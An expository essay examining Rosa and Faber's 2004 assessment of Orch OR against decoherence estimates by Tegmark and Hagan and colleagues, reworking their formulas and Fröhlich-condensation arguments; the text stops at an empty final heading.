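# Rosa and Faber on whether quantum models of mind survive environmental decoherence

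## What the dispute is about and how long a quantum state would have to last

Quantum models of mind trace consciousness to quantum states in the brain. The usual objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for such states to last. The best known of these theories is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, which the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff published in the mid-1990s. In 2004 Rosa and Faber's *Quantum Models of Mind* examined whether such theories are compatible with decoherence, the process by which a system's surroundings destroy its quantum behaviour. They concluded that Orch OR is not, because it needs quantum states that last far longer than decoherence permits. But they did not conclude that the brain must be classical. They proposed that quantum states do form in the brain, and that a conscious moment occurs when decoherence,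 rather than gravity as Penrose had proposed, breaks up such a state.

### Superposition and decoherence

Quantum mechanics allows a system to be in a superposition, a state that combines two or more alternatives, such as two positions or two shapes of a protein. The alternatives keep a fixed phase relation, called coherence, which lets them interfere as overlapping water waves do. This interference distinguishes a superposition from mere ignorance about which alternative holds, and quantum computers depend on it. Decoherence is the loss of coherence that occurs when the surroundings become correlated with the alternatives.

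Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, gives the example of a tiny grain in a jar of water. The grain starts in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. A water molecule that arrives at the left-hand place bounces off if the grain is there and flies on if it is not. The molecule's path now depends on where the grain is, so after this one collision the superposition is gone for all practical purposes.

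A density matrix, the mathematical description of a quantum system's state, shows what has changed. For a grain with equal chances of being on the left and on the right, the matrices before and after the collision are

$$\rho_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho_{\text{after}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

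The diagonal entries are the probabilities of finding the grain on the left and on the right. The off-diagonal entries measure coherence. To describe the grain alone, one averages over the molecule's possible states, which multiplies each off-diagonal entry by the overlap between the molecule's two possible final states. If those final states are the same, the overlap is one and the grain's coherence is unchanged. If they are quite different, the overlap is close to zero.

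The probabilities survive decoherence, but one can no longer tell from the grain alone that it was ever in two places rather than in one unknown place. Decoherence does not select a place, since the second matrix still lists both. Penrose proposes that gravity makes the selection, and Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, object that decoherence supplies "merely a pragmatic procedure" and no account of what is real. Anyone who replaces gravity with decoherence, as Rosa and Faber do, faces this difficulty.

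Decoherence is also much faster than friction. A single molecule carries off a tiny share of the grain's momentum, roughly the ratio of the two masses, but nearly all the information about where the grain was. A system can therefore keep its energy for a long time and lose its coherence almost at once. Tegmark suspects that people who expect large quantum states in the brain have sometimes confused the two timescales. A collision leaves a superposition intact if it is narrower than the molecule's quantum wavelength, which for water at body temperature is about 0.03 nanometres.

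### Microtubules and the Orch OR cycle

Orch OR places its quantum states in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders inside cells that are about 24 nanometres wide. Thirteen parallel filaments of the protein tubulin form the wall of each cylinder. Each tubulin molecule is about 8 nanometres long and has two similar halves. Its electric charge is unevenly distributed, which makes it a dipole. Microtubules help hold a cell in shape, serve as tracks for the proteins that transport its cargo, and separate the chromosomes when it divides. Neurons do not divide once they have formed, so their microtubules can stay in place indefinitely.

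Hameroff had argued since the early 1980s that microtubules also process information. On that view, each tubulin switches between two shapes under the influence of its neighbours, like the squares of a cellular automaton, a grid in which every square updates by a fixed local rule. This is classical computing. Penrose had proposed in a 1989 book that consciousness involves a quantum computation that ends in a gravitational collapse, but he had no candidate for the computer. In *orch or*, Hameroff recalls reading the book and thinking that microtubules "fit the bill perfectly".

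Hameroff and Penrose formed their joint theory in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* by supposing that a tubulin can take both shapes at once, which would make it a quantum bit. (Their 2014 review drops the change of shape and relies on two states of the dipole.) The cycle they describe begins when tubulins enter a superposition that spreads through many neurons. While it lasts, neighbouring tubulins act on one another and many patterns develop in parallel. Hameroff and Penrose identify this quantum computation with preconscious processing, during which the person is not yet aware of anything. As more tubulins join, the superposition involves more displaced mass, until it reaches a threshold at which gravity makes it collapse. One pattern remains, and every tubulin has a definite shape again.

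Penrose calls this kind of collapse objective reduction. In Orch OR, each collapse is a conscious moment, and a series of these moments makes up the stream of consciousness. The pattern that remains after the collapse then affects the neuron's synapses. The word "orchestrated" refers to other proteins that attach to microtubules. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that these proteins tune the superposition and so influence which patterns can result.

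The tubulins' superposition must collapse before the surroundings become correlated with it. If water molecules and ions become correlated with the tubulins, their displaced mass soon exceeds that of the tubulins, and the outcome of the collapse is random. Hameroff and Penrose need an outcome that is neither random nor algorithmic, because Penrose holds that human understanding is non-computable. A superposition that decoheres early is therefore useless to Orch OR, no matter how much computation it has already performed.

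### How long gravity takes

Penrose's rule for the average time until collapse is

$$t = \frac{\hbar}{E},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, about $10^{-34}$ joule-seconds, and $E$ is the gravitational self-energy of the superposition. Penrose (2026), in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, explains how to work out $E$. Imagine two copies of the object that exactly coincide, and pull one away until the two are as far apart as the alternatives in the superposition. The work this costs against gravity, with all other forces ignored, is $E$.

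The argument for the rule starts from general relativity, in which a mass curves the spacetime around it. A mass in two places would therefore produce two different geometries at once, and physics has no accepted way of combining them. Penrose argues that this mismatch makes the energy of the superposition uncertain by about $E$. In quantum mechanics, a state with uncertain energy has a finite lifetime, as an unstable atomic nucleus does, and the lifetime $t$ shrinks in proportion as the uncertainty grows. Displacing more mass increases $E$, so larger superpositions collapse sooner. According to the 2014 review by Hameroff and Penrose, an isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a ten-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than $10^{-43}$ seconds.

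Hameroff and Penrose originally took $t$ to be 500 milliseconds for conscious events, based on experiments by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and others on the time between the start of preconscious brain activity and awareness. The rule then gives an $E$ of about $2 \times 10^{-34}$ joules, roughly twenty trillion times smaller than the thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature.

Hameroff and Penrose estimated the number of tubulins needed by treating a tubulin as a collection of carbon nuclei, each of which shifts by more than its own width. A carbon nucleus has a mass $m$ of $2 \times 10^{-26}$ kilograms, and they gave it a radius $a$ of $2.5 \times 10^{-15}$ metres. Its self-energy is roughly $Gm^2/a$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, or $10^{-47}$ joules. A tubulin contains about 110,000 protons and neutrons, enough for some 9,000 carbon nuclei, so its self-energy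 is about $10^{-43}$ joules. Dividing the total self-energy required by this figure gives two billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose, using rounder figures, get $10^9$.

The number of tubulins needed depends heavily on how the mass is assumed to be distributed. When they treated each half of the protein as a smooth sphere that shifts by a tenth of its radius, they calculated that they would need $6 \times 10^{13}$ tubulins. They preferred to treat the mass as concentrated in the nuclei because this gives the largest self-energy, and the largest contribution determines the time of collapse.

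Since $E$ is proportional to the number of tubulins, a collapse twenty times as fast needs twenty times as many tubulins. To convert the number of tubulins into a number of neurons, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński assume in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* that a tenth of a neuron's tubulins become coherent, or about a million per neuron. Their reply to Tegmark first circulated as a preprint, and the published version extends the series down to one microsecond.

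| Time until collapse | Energy $E$ (joules) | Tubulins in superposition | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | $2 \times 10^{-34}$ | $10^9$ | $10^3$ |
| 25 milliseconds | $4 \times 10^{-33}$ | $2 \times 10^{10}$ | $2 \times 10^4$ |
| 1 microsecond | $10^{-28}$ | about $10^{14}$ | about $10^8$ |

The last row is accurate only to an order of magnitude (strict proportionality gives $5 \times 10^{14}$ tubulins). Even so, $10^8$ neurons are a thousandth of the brain's total.

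The rule remains a conjecture. The physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at the same collapse time earlier, and his version also predicts that matter should heat up slightly as its small superpositions collapse. An underground experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy, published in 2021, appears to have ruled out that heating. Penrose accepts the result and proposes a version of collapse without heating, but it involves effects that seem to run backwards in time.

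### Three papers and the test they share

All three papers in the dispute appeared in *Physical Review E*. Tegmark, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, submitted his in July 1999, and the journal published it in 2000. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński were circulating a reply by May 2000 and published it in June 2002. Luiz Pinguelli Rosa, of the University of Rio de Janeiro, and Jean Faber, of Brazil's National Laboratory of Scientific Computing, submitted their assessment in November 2002, and it came out in 2004.

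None of the authors is entirely neutral. Hameroff co-authored both the theory and its defence, and Tuszyński had been publishing with him on the electrical properties of microtubules since 1995. Tegmark sees no evidence that quantum theory needs an added collapse, which would leave Penrose's mechanism with nothing to explain. Rosa and Faber are promoting their own model, which requires Orch OR to be wrong but quantum models of the brain to remain viable.

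Both sides agree that coherence must outlast the process it is meant to drive. Tegmark compares the decoherence time with the dynamical time, which is how long a system takes to do whatever it characteristically does. The system can behave quantum-mechanically if coherence lasts much longer than the dynamical time, but it is classical for all practical purposes if coherence vanishes much sooner. Tegmark puts the dynamical time at $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ seconds for the firing of a neuron, and at $10^{-2}$ to 1 second for thought, speech and movement. Hagan and colleagues accept the comparison but use Penrose's collapse time instead of the dynamical time, because in Orch OR a superposition only needs to last until gravity collapses it.

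Rosa and Faber judge Orch OR by the original requirement that a quantum state last 500 milliseconds. They also compare gravitational collapse with decoherence in something simpler than a brain. Penrose estimates that gravity would need about $10^{-6}$ seconds to collapse the quantum state of a water drop a hundredth of a millimetre across. Rosa and Faber give a typical decoherence time of $10^{-23}$ seconds for an object of about that size. Their own model has no gravitational threshold to reach, so its quantum states don't need to last 500 milliseconds. But a state that decoherence ends must still last long enough to compute something, and Rosa and Faber specify only "a very short time, like a flash".

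The time Orch OR requires has fallen over the years. Hagan and colleagues came to allow a microsecond, which is 500,000 times shorter than 500 milliseconds but still longer than Rosa and Faber's own decoherence times, which are a billionth of a second at most. In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose reduced the requirement to $10^{-8}$ seconds. They suggested that conscious moments might follow the beat between two fast vibrations. For example, oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz drift in and out of step forty times a second, a rate familiar from recordings of brain waves. Each collapse could then be very brief while conscious moments occurred at the slower rate.

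Under Penrose's rule, though, a shorter time before collapse requires more of the brain. The review gives a figure of $10^9$ neurons, or one per cent of the brain, for a collapse after $10^{-8}$ seconds. It also gives 20,000 neurons for a collapse after 25 milliseconds, with one tubulin in a thousand coherent. If that fraction stays the same, a collapse after $10^{-8}$ seconds would require $5 \times 10^{10}$ neurons, or half the brain.

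## Three calculations of how long a superposition in a microtubule lasts

The three papers' estimates of a microtubule's decoherence time range from $10^{-13}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds, although all three use the same basic calculation. The microtubule exerts an electric force on an ion in the surrounding fluid, and that force differs slightly between the alternatives of the superposition. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about what is in superposition and about the distance between the alternatives.

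### Tegmark's charged kink

Tegmark considers a kink, a place on the microtubule where the tubulins' dipoles reverse direction and electric charge collects. He estimates the charge from an earlier model in which each of the 13 filaments carries 18 doubly charged calcium ions. That makes 468 elementary charges, and the reversal doubles this to 936, or roughly 1,000. Since a kink can travel along the tube, it could in principle be in a superposition of two places a distance $s$ apart.

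Suppose that a singly charged ion floats a distance $a$ from the kink. The force between them is $KNe^2/a^2$, where $K$ is Coulomb's constant, $N$ is the number of elementary charges in the kink and $e$ is the size of one such charge. If the kink were in its other place, the force would differ by a fraction of roughly $s/a$, which comes to $KNe^2s/a^3$. Over a time $t$, this difference alters the ion's momentum by $KNe^2st/a^3$. But heat already makes the ion's momentum uncertain by about $\sqrt{mkT}$, where $m$ is the ion's mass, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. Once the alteration exceeds that uncertainty, the ion's two possible final states barely overlap, and the kink has lost its coherence. Setting the two quantities equal gives the decoherence time:

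$$\tau \approx \frac{a^3\sqrt{mkT}}{KNe^2s}.$$

Most of the force on the ion is the same wherever the kink is. This part gives the ion the same momentum in both alternatives, so the ion carries no record of the kink's position. It can shift the phase between the alternatives, but it doesn't shrink the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix. Only the difference in force between the alternatives causes decoherence. Physicists call this difference a tidal force, because the Moon raises tides by pulling harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. It weakens with the cube of the distance, which is why the formula contains $a^3$.

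Tegmark's own derivation starts from the spread in the ion's position. He assumes the smallest spread that the uncertainty principle allows. This favours coherence, because a more spread-out ion would be subject to a wider range of forces, which would destroy the superposition sooner.

Rosa and Faber spell out a set of inputs: an ion of 18 proton masses, a temperature of 309 kelvin, $N = 1{,}000$, and 24 nanometres (the width of a microtubule) for both $a$ and $s$. The momentum uncertainty is then $1.1 \times 10^{-23}$ kilogram-metres per second, and

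$$\tau \approx \frac{(24 \times 10^{-9})^2 \times 1.1 \times 10^{-23}}{9 \times 10^9 \times 10^3 \times (1.6 \times 10^{-19})^2} \approx 3 \times 10^{-14}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Tegmark rounds this to $10^{-13}$. The choice of ion hardly matters, since sodium, with a mass of 23 protons, would lengthen the time by about an eighth. Tegmark also leaves out about a thousand other ions that are only slightly farther away, all of which would shorten the time. The derivation assumes that $s$ is small compared with $a$, but here they are equal, so the result is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

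Tegmark finds that a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting decoheres in $10^{-20}$ seconds. Firing lets about a million sodium ions through the cell membrane, which is about 10 nanometres thick, so in the superposition each of these ions is on both sides of the membrane. A collision with another ion or a water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, coherence would last about $10^{-14}$ seconds. Hagan and colleagues accept that superpositions of firing and resting are unlikely, but reply that neither Orch OR nor any other contemporary quantum model uses them.

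### The reply: a dipole in place of a charge

Hagan and colleagues concede much less about microtubules. They object that Tegmark attacked a model nobody holds. The kink comes from a classical account of energy transport, which Tuszyński himself had helped develop, whereas Orch OR puts the shape of each tubulin in superposition.

They are right about Orch OR, but not about the field as a whole. The physicists Nick Mavromatos and D. V. Nanopoulos had been working on a quantum version of such kinks since 1995, and the reply cites their estimates of $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds for electrical excitations in microtubules, with $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ seconds for a kink like Tegmark's. Mavromatos (2010), in *Quantum Mechanical Aspects of Cell Microtubules*, interprets the shortest of these times as the time a coherent kink takes to form, and describes the approximations behind it as crude. Decoherence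 then follows within $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ seconds. Mavromatos considers this too short for conscious perception but long enough to carry energy along a microtubule a thousandth of a millimetre long. The model requires a thin layer of ordered water to shield the tubulins, and it assumes that their dipoles line up spontaneously at body temperature. Experiments on isolated microtubules could not confirm this alignment. The model is therefore only weak evidence for times longer than Tegmark's, and it does not support the times Orch OR originally required.

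Hagan and colleagues also say that Tegmark's kink charge has the wrong units, since he describes the polarisation as a dipole moment and then treats its change along the tube as a charge per unit length. The units work out if the polarisation is a dipole moment per unit length, as is usual for a line, so the fault is in the wording. Their better objection is that a tubulin which only changes shape does not produce a kink with a thousand charges. They add that ions in the fluid screen any exposed charge within about a nanometre. Tegmark had ignored screening, arguing that the nearest ions, which do the screening, also cause most of the decoherence.

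The reply therefore treats tubulin as a dipole. A dipole's strength, or moment $p$, is the charge at either end multiplied by the distance between the ends. The force it exerts on an ion falls with the cube of the distance, and the tidal part falls with the fourth power. This leads to

$$\tau \approx \frac{a^4\sqrt{mkT}}{3Keps},$$

apart from a factor for the angles, which is usually close to one. A computer simulation of tubulin, which left out the protein's charged tail, had put the total moment at 1,714 debye (a water molecule has about 1.85). Only 337 debye of this points along the microtubule, or $1.1 \times 10^{-27}$ coulomb-metres, and Hagan and colleagues use this component alone.

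They then change three other inputs. They move the ion in to 14 nanometres, which is the microtubule's radius plus the typical gap between ions. They give the surroundings a dielectric constant of about 10, because water and protein weaken electric forces, and this multiplies the time by ten. They also make the separation millions of times smaller, reducing it from Tegmark's 24 nanometres to a few femtometres, the width of an atomic nucleus. Their result is $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds. A separation of 5 femtometres, the diameter of the carbon nucleus in the gravitational calculation, gives $2 \times 10^{-4}$ seconds, close to the top of that range.

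Hagan and colleagues observe that such long times undermine the derivation's assumption that coherence vanishes before the ion or the microtubule has had time to do anything else. They treat this as an objection to Tegmark, but it applies to their own figure too, because they obtained it from a modified version of the same formula. They also object to how the formula depends on temperature, and they suggest that gel and a supply of energy could prolong coherence further.

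### Rosa and Faber return to the larger separation

Rosa and Faber accept the dipole but go back to Tegmark's distances. With $p = 10^{-27}$ coulomb-metres and $a = s = 24$ nanometres, the dipole formula gives

$$\tau \approx \frac{(24 \times 10^{-9})^3 \times 1.1 \times 10^{-23}}{3 \times 9 \times 10^9 \times 1.6 \times 10^{-19} \times 10^{-27}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-11}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Their text gives $10^{-10}$. They do not show how the time varies with the separation $s$, but the two are inversely proportional. All the rows below use an ion 24 nanometres away and no dielectric constant.

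| What acts on the ion | Separation $s$ | Decoherence time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 1,000 $e$ (Tegmark) | 24 nanometres | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Dipole of $10^{-27}$ coulomb-metres (Rosa and Faber) | 24 nanometres | $4 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| The same dipole | 0.2 nanometres | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| The same dipole | 5 femtometres | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The last row matches the reply even though it omits the nearer ion and the dielectric constant. Those two changes almost cancel, since the nearer ion divides the time by about nine and the dielectric constant multiplies it by ten. The separation accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, a factor of about five million, between Rosa and Faber's result and that of Hagan and colleagues. Replacing the charge with a dipole accounts for a factor of only about 1,300 between Tegmark's result and those of the other two papers.

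Rosa and Faber give no argument for their separation $s$ of 24 nanometres, though one would expect them to. They rederive the dipole formula from the Schrödinger equation, which supports the formula's form but not any particular value of $s$. A kink could reasonably travel 24 nanometres, but the distance does not suit Orch OR, because it is three times the length of a tubulin, and no tubulin moves that far by changing shape. Rosa and Faber have combined the dipole from one model with the separation from another, so their calculation does not refute the reply.

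The preprint of their paper also gives inconsistent results. Its text describes the $10^{-10}$ seconds for the dipole as a return to "our previous result", though no such result precedes it. Its table instead lists $10^{-16}$ seconds for the dipole, and $10^{-9}$ seconds for the interaction between microtubule and ion. Neither figure in the table follows from the stated inputs, which give about $10^{-13}$ seconds with the charge formula. Rosa and Faber then write that both results are lower than Tegmark's and higher than those of Hagan and colleagues. This is wrong for both times in the table. If they meant rates of decoherence, it would be right for $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-10}$ seconds, but still wrong for $10^{-16}$. The range from the reply by Hagan and colleagues starts at $10^{-6}$ seconds in the text and at $10^{-5}$ in the table. Of all the preprint's figures, its formulas reproduce only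 the $10^{-10}$ seconds in the text, and only roughly. The journal version may have corrected some of these errors.

### Is the width of a nucleus the right separation?

The femtometre value comes from the gravitational calculation. Nearly all the mass of an atom is in its nucleus, so the self-energy rises steeply until each nucleus has moved clear of its copy. Hagan and colleagues point out that further movement, even to infinity, leaves the order of magnitude unchanged. The width of a nucleus is therefore the smallest movement that gives gravity roughly its full effect. Tubulin may move farther, and the reply assumes that a change of shape shifts the protein's mass by about a tenth of the radius of one of its halves, or 0.2 nanometres. With that distance the dipole formula gives $4 \times 10^{-9}$ seconds, about 40,000 times shorter than with 5 femtometres.

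There is a deeper problem, which none of the three papers raises. An ion responds to the positions of charges, not of masses. The dipole formula describes one unchanging dipole in two places. If tubulin's two shapes distribute their charge differently, then the dipole itself differs between them by some amount $\Delta p$, and the force on the ion differs by about $Ke\,\Delta p/a^3$ even if the protein as a whole stays where it is. The argument used for the kink then gives

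$$\tau \approx \frac{a^3\sqrt{mkT}}{Ke\,\Delta p},$$

and the separation of the nuclei drops out altogether.

The size of $\Delta p$ depends on how the two shapes differ. In Mavromatos's model, unpaired charge moves between two pockets about 4 nanometres apart, and the dipole turns by about 29 degrees. Hameroff, Nip and colleagues (2002), in *Conduction pathways in microtubules, biological quantum computation, and consciousness*, cite an experiment on single filaments in which one half of a tubulin shifted by 27 degrees. They caution that neighbouring tubulins may prevent such a large movement in an intact microtubule.

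Turning a dipole of $10^{-27}$ coulomb-metres by 29 degrees changes the dipole vector by about half its magnitude. With the reply's distance and dielectric constant, the superposition would then last $4 \times 10^{-10}$ seconds. A much smaller change, in which one electron moves by 0.2 nanometres, would give $7 \times 10^{-9}$ seconds. These estimates are rough, but both are far shorter than $10^{-4}$ seconds. For a superposition to last that long, the dipoles of the two shapes would have to agree to within one part in 500,000.

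Such a close match would be hard to reconcile with Orch OR, in which tubulins compute by responding to one another's dipoles. A difference that affects a neighbouring tubulin is likely to affect a nearby ion too. In their review, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) make it fairly clear that the femtometres describe how the nuclei respond, not how far the charge moves. They put the dipoles in superposition and write that these move the nuclei "slightly (femtometers)".

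A defender of the theory still has two possible responses. Hameroff and Penrose also allow for magnetic dipoles, which arise from electron spin, and this electrical estimate does not apply to them. Some electric dipoles also fluctuate so quickly that an ion might respond only to their average, which could be nearly the same in both states. But these possibilities need separate calculations, and the reply's calculation uses a permanent electric dipole.

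Rosa and Faber's figure is therefore more plausible than their reason for it. A decoherence time between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-8}$ seconds is about what one would expect for a single tubulin whose two states differ appreciably in charge.

The dipole formula covers one tubulin and one ion, but Orch OR needs at least a billion tubulins in one superposition. In Tegmark's treatment, each ion multiplies the off-diagonal entries by a factor of about $e^{-t^2/2\tau^2}$ (where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms), and the factors for separate ions multiply together. If $n$ tubulins each have their own ion, the decoherence time is therefore divided by $\sqrt{n}$. None of the three papers applies this to the dipole calculation. For a billion tubulins, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 30,000, which would reduce even the reply's $10^{-4}$ seconds to $3 \times 10^{-9}$ seconds, unless something in the cell keeps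 the ions away.

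## Whether the formula holds at body temperature and whether cells could prolong coherence

Every estimate so far comes from Tegmark's formula or a variant of it, and Hagan and colleagues argue that the formula itself is unsound. It makes decoherence time grow with the square root of the temperature, which implies that a superposition should vanish fastest near absolute zero. This contradicts experience, since superconductors and many quantum computers work only in the cold. The objection also applies to the reply's dipole formula, which contains the same square root, so if the objection succeeds, the reply's estimate of $10^{-4}$ seconds is unsupported too.

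### Where the square root comes from

Before Tegmark brings in the temperature, his decoherence time is

$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar a^3}{KNe^2 s\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the spread in the ion's position. The temperature enters only through $\lambda$, which Tegmark sets to the quantum minimum of about $\hbar/\sqrt{mkT}$. Cooling the ion narrows its momentum spread, which widens the minimum position spread and so shortens the calculated time.

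Rosa and Faber point out that this derivation assumes a $\lambda$ much smaller than the distance $a$ to the ion. If $\lambda$ is much larger, most of the ion's quantum state lies far from the microtubule, where the tidal force is weak. They estimate the time in that case as

$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar\lambda^2}{KNe^2 s} = \frac{\hbar^3}{KNe^2 s\,mkT},$$

which grows as the temperature falls. For a dipole the growth is steeper still, as $T^{-3/2}$.

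The crossover between the two formulas occurs where $\lambda$ equals the distance between ion and microtubule, 24 nanometres. At 309 kelvin, an ion of 18 proton masses has a $\lambda$ of about 0.01 nanometres, some 2,600 times smaller than that distance. Because $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, it reaches 24 nanometres only near 50 microkelvin. The table applies the appropriate formula to Tegmark's kink, with 24 nanometres for both $a$ and $s$.

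| Temperature | Position spread $\lambda$ (nanometres) | Decoherence time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 309 kelvin | 0.009 | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| 1 kelvin | 0.16 | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 50 microkelvin | 23 | about $10^{-17}$ |
| 1 microkelvin | 160 | $5 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 20 nanokelvin | 1,200 | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |

Hagan and colleagues had argued that Tegmark's assumptions should hold best at low temperatures, because both the ion and the microtubule should then stay close to their average positions. Rosa and Faber noticed that in Tegmark's calculation the ion instead strays far from its average position in the cold.

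But Rosa and Faber's repair is less complete than they suggest. It removes the absurd result at absolute zero but leaves the wrong trend above 50 microkelvin. Their example of coherence in the cold is superconductivity, which occurs at several kelvin and above, where the repaired theory still gives shorter decoherence times than at body temperature.

A better answer to the objection is that the formula describes a free ion in a liquid, and at a few kelvin water is ice. In ice, neighbouring molecules confine each ion, so its position spread stays small however cold it gets, and a weak force usually cannot change its state. As Rosa and Faber say, the formula is not a general law of decoherence. Between body temperature and the freezing point of water, the disputed square root changes the decoherence time by only about 6 per cent, so the objection does not undermine the estimates for a living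 brain.

### How long the calculation can ignore motion

Hagan and colleagues' other objection is stronger. They argue that the derivation holds only if coherence vanishes before the microtubule or the ion has moved much. Tegmark gives $5 \times 10^{-7}$ seconds as the time a kink takes to travel along a short microtubule. Using the formula is therefore consistent with Rosa and Faber's $10^{-10}$ seconds, which is 5,000 times shorter, but not with the reply's $10^{-4}$ seconds, which is 200 times longer.

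The formula also assumes that the ion stays in place. A small ion in water drifts less than a nanometre in $10^{-10}$ seconds, but several hundred nanometres in $10^{-4}$ seconds. By then it would have left the microtubule's neighbourhood, and many other ions would have come and gone, each with its own effect on the tubulin. So if a superposition separates a tubulin's charge by only a few femtometres, neither version of the formula can be used to calculate how long it lasts.

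### Water, gel and pumped energy

A cell might still prolong coherence by keeping ions away from its microtubules or by undoing the damage the ions cause. Hagan and colleagues suggest several ways of doing each.

Neutron diffraction shows a few ordered layers of water on surfaces like those of microtubules. Tegmark accepts that ordered water might protect the inside of the tube, but doubts that the water outside could be ordered, because it fills the whole cell. Hagan and colleagues answer that only the water closest to the microtubule has to be ordered. This disagreement hardly affects the disputed numbers, because Tegmark had already left collisions with water molecules out of his microtubule estimate. Ordered water would lengthen his estimated decoherence time only if it also kept ions out.

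Actin gel is meant to do that. Actin is another protein of the cell's scaffolding, and it can form a gel around bundles of microtubules. In Orch OR, the gel encloses them during the quantum computation and then liquefies, so that the result can reach the rest of the cell. Hagan and colleagues suppose that the gel pushes the nearest ion about ten times farther away, and they arrive at $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ seconds. (This thousandfold gain fits the charge formula, which contains $a^3$. Their dipole formula contains $a^4$ and would give up to a full second.)

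Ions are normally about 2 nanometres apart, so more than a million of them lie within 140 nanometres of any given tubulin. For the supposition to hold, the gel would have to exclude them all, which seems difficult because it is largely salty water. The supposition also contradicts the reply's argument for replacing Tegmark's charge with a dipole, which relies on ions within a nanometre of the microtubule to screen its charge.

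Another suggestion is that cells could prolong coherence through error correction. Quantum computers can protect a quantum bit by spreading it over several physical ones and repeatedly checking these against one another. Hagan and colleagues propose that microtubules compute along their length and correct errors along helical paths around the tube. They do not say what would carry out the checks, which would have to happen faster than decoherence.

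They also compare the microtubule to a laser, which keeps its light coherent at room temperature because a power source replaces energy faster than the laser loses it. In the cell, the energy might come from GTP, a molecule that tubulin splits, but they give no rate for this supply. Even with a higher rate, the comparison would still be weak, because a laser's pump drives the light towards one kind of collective state, whatever state it was in before, while a quantum computation has to preserve a superposition that depends on the input. A pump that drove every superposition towards the same state would erase the computation.

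### The Fröhlich process

Rosa and Faber also need something to sustain coherence, and they choose a version of the same idea. In 1968 the physicist Herbert Fröhlich showed that when a set of vibrations receives a steady supply of energy, nearly all of it can end up in the vibration with the lowest frequency. *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics*, a recent review, describes the mechanism. The vibrations exchange energy with one another and with their warm surroundings, and these exchanges tend to move energy to lower frequencies. Once the supply exceeds a threshold, the higher-frequency vibrations cannot absorb the excess, and it accumulates in the lowest one. Physicists call the result a condensate, by analogy with the collective quantum state that some gases enter near absolute zero.

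Rosa and Faber believe that "some kind of Fröhlich process" acts in the brain. They don't calculate the threshold for this process or how long the coherence would last, and their decoherence formulas don't include an energy supply. These omissions are a serious gap because their claim that quantum models of the brain remain viable depends on this process.

Five years later, Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and colleagues did the calculation in *Weak, strong, and coherent regimes of Fröhlich condensation* (2009). They distinguished three kinds of condensate. A weak one can alter the speed of chemical reactions. A strong one puts a lot of energy into a single vibration. Only a coherent one puts that energy into a single quantum state, as a quantum theory of mind requires. They found that coherent condensates need enormous energies, are extremely fragile and cannot form in a biological environment.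 They accepted that a vibration at about 8 megahertz, which the physicist Jiří Pokorný had observed in microtubules, might be a weak condensate.

In *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness*, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) report that even the classical effects of condensation become significant only if parts of the system are hotter than 500 kelvin while the surroundings stay at room temperature. They also report that quantum processes involving the motion of electrons usually decohere within 10 femtoseconds to 30 picoseconds ($10^{-14}$ to $3 \times 10^{-11}$ seconds). Even 30 picoseconds is about 800 million times shorter than the 25 milliseconds of the standard Orch OR cycle, and about 300 times shorter than the $10^{-8}$ seconds that Hameroff and Penrose now allow as an alternative.

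Reimers and colleagues also complain that Orch OR no longer has a definite quantum bit. They had shown that the original one, a tubulin that switches shape, would involve an irreversible chemical reaction and not a vibration. Hameroff and Penrose then replaced it with electric or magnetic dipoles. Reimers and colleagues reply that the proposed electric dipoles are momentary fluctuations, not states that could store a 0 or a 1. They also mention nuclear spins as a candidate. Nuclear spins interact weakly with their surroundings, so they might well stay coherent for longer, but this also makes it hard to see how they could affect a synapse. Nobody has yet said which nuclei these would be.

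In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose concede that driving microtubule vibrations by splitting GTP would take too much energy and produce too much heat. They defend condensation more firmly, objecting that Reimers and colleagues modelled a microtubule as a one-dimensional chain of tubulins, whereas an earlier two-dimensional simulation found Fröhlich resonances at the places where other proteins attach. This is a fair criticism of the model, but finding resonances at those places does not show how long a quantum state survives.

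Physicists have since reported Fröhlich condensation in a protein, which *Cellular effects of terahertz waves* describes as the first experimental observation. The 2009 paper's statement that nobody had documented a clear example may so be out of date. But energy can collect in one vibration without forming the single quantum state that distinguishes coherent condensates from weak and strong ones.

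The 2009 result is at least as damaging to Rosa and Faber's proposal as to Orch OR. Their quantum state has to last only a moment, but the Fröhlich process is the only mechanism they offer for producing it.

### What experiments on microtubules have measured

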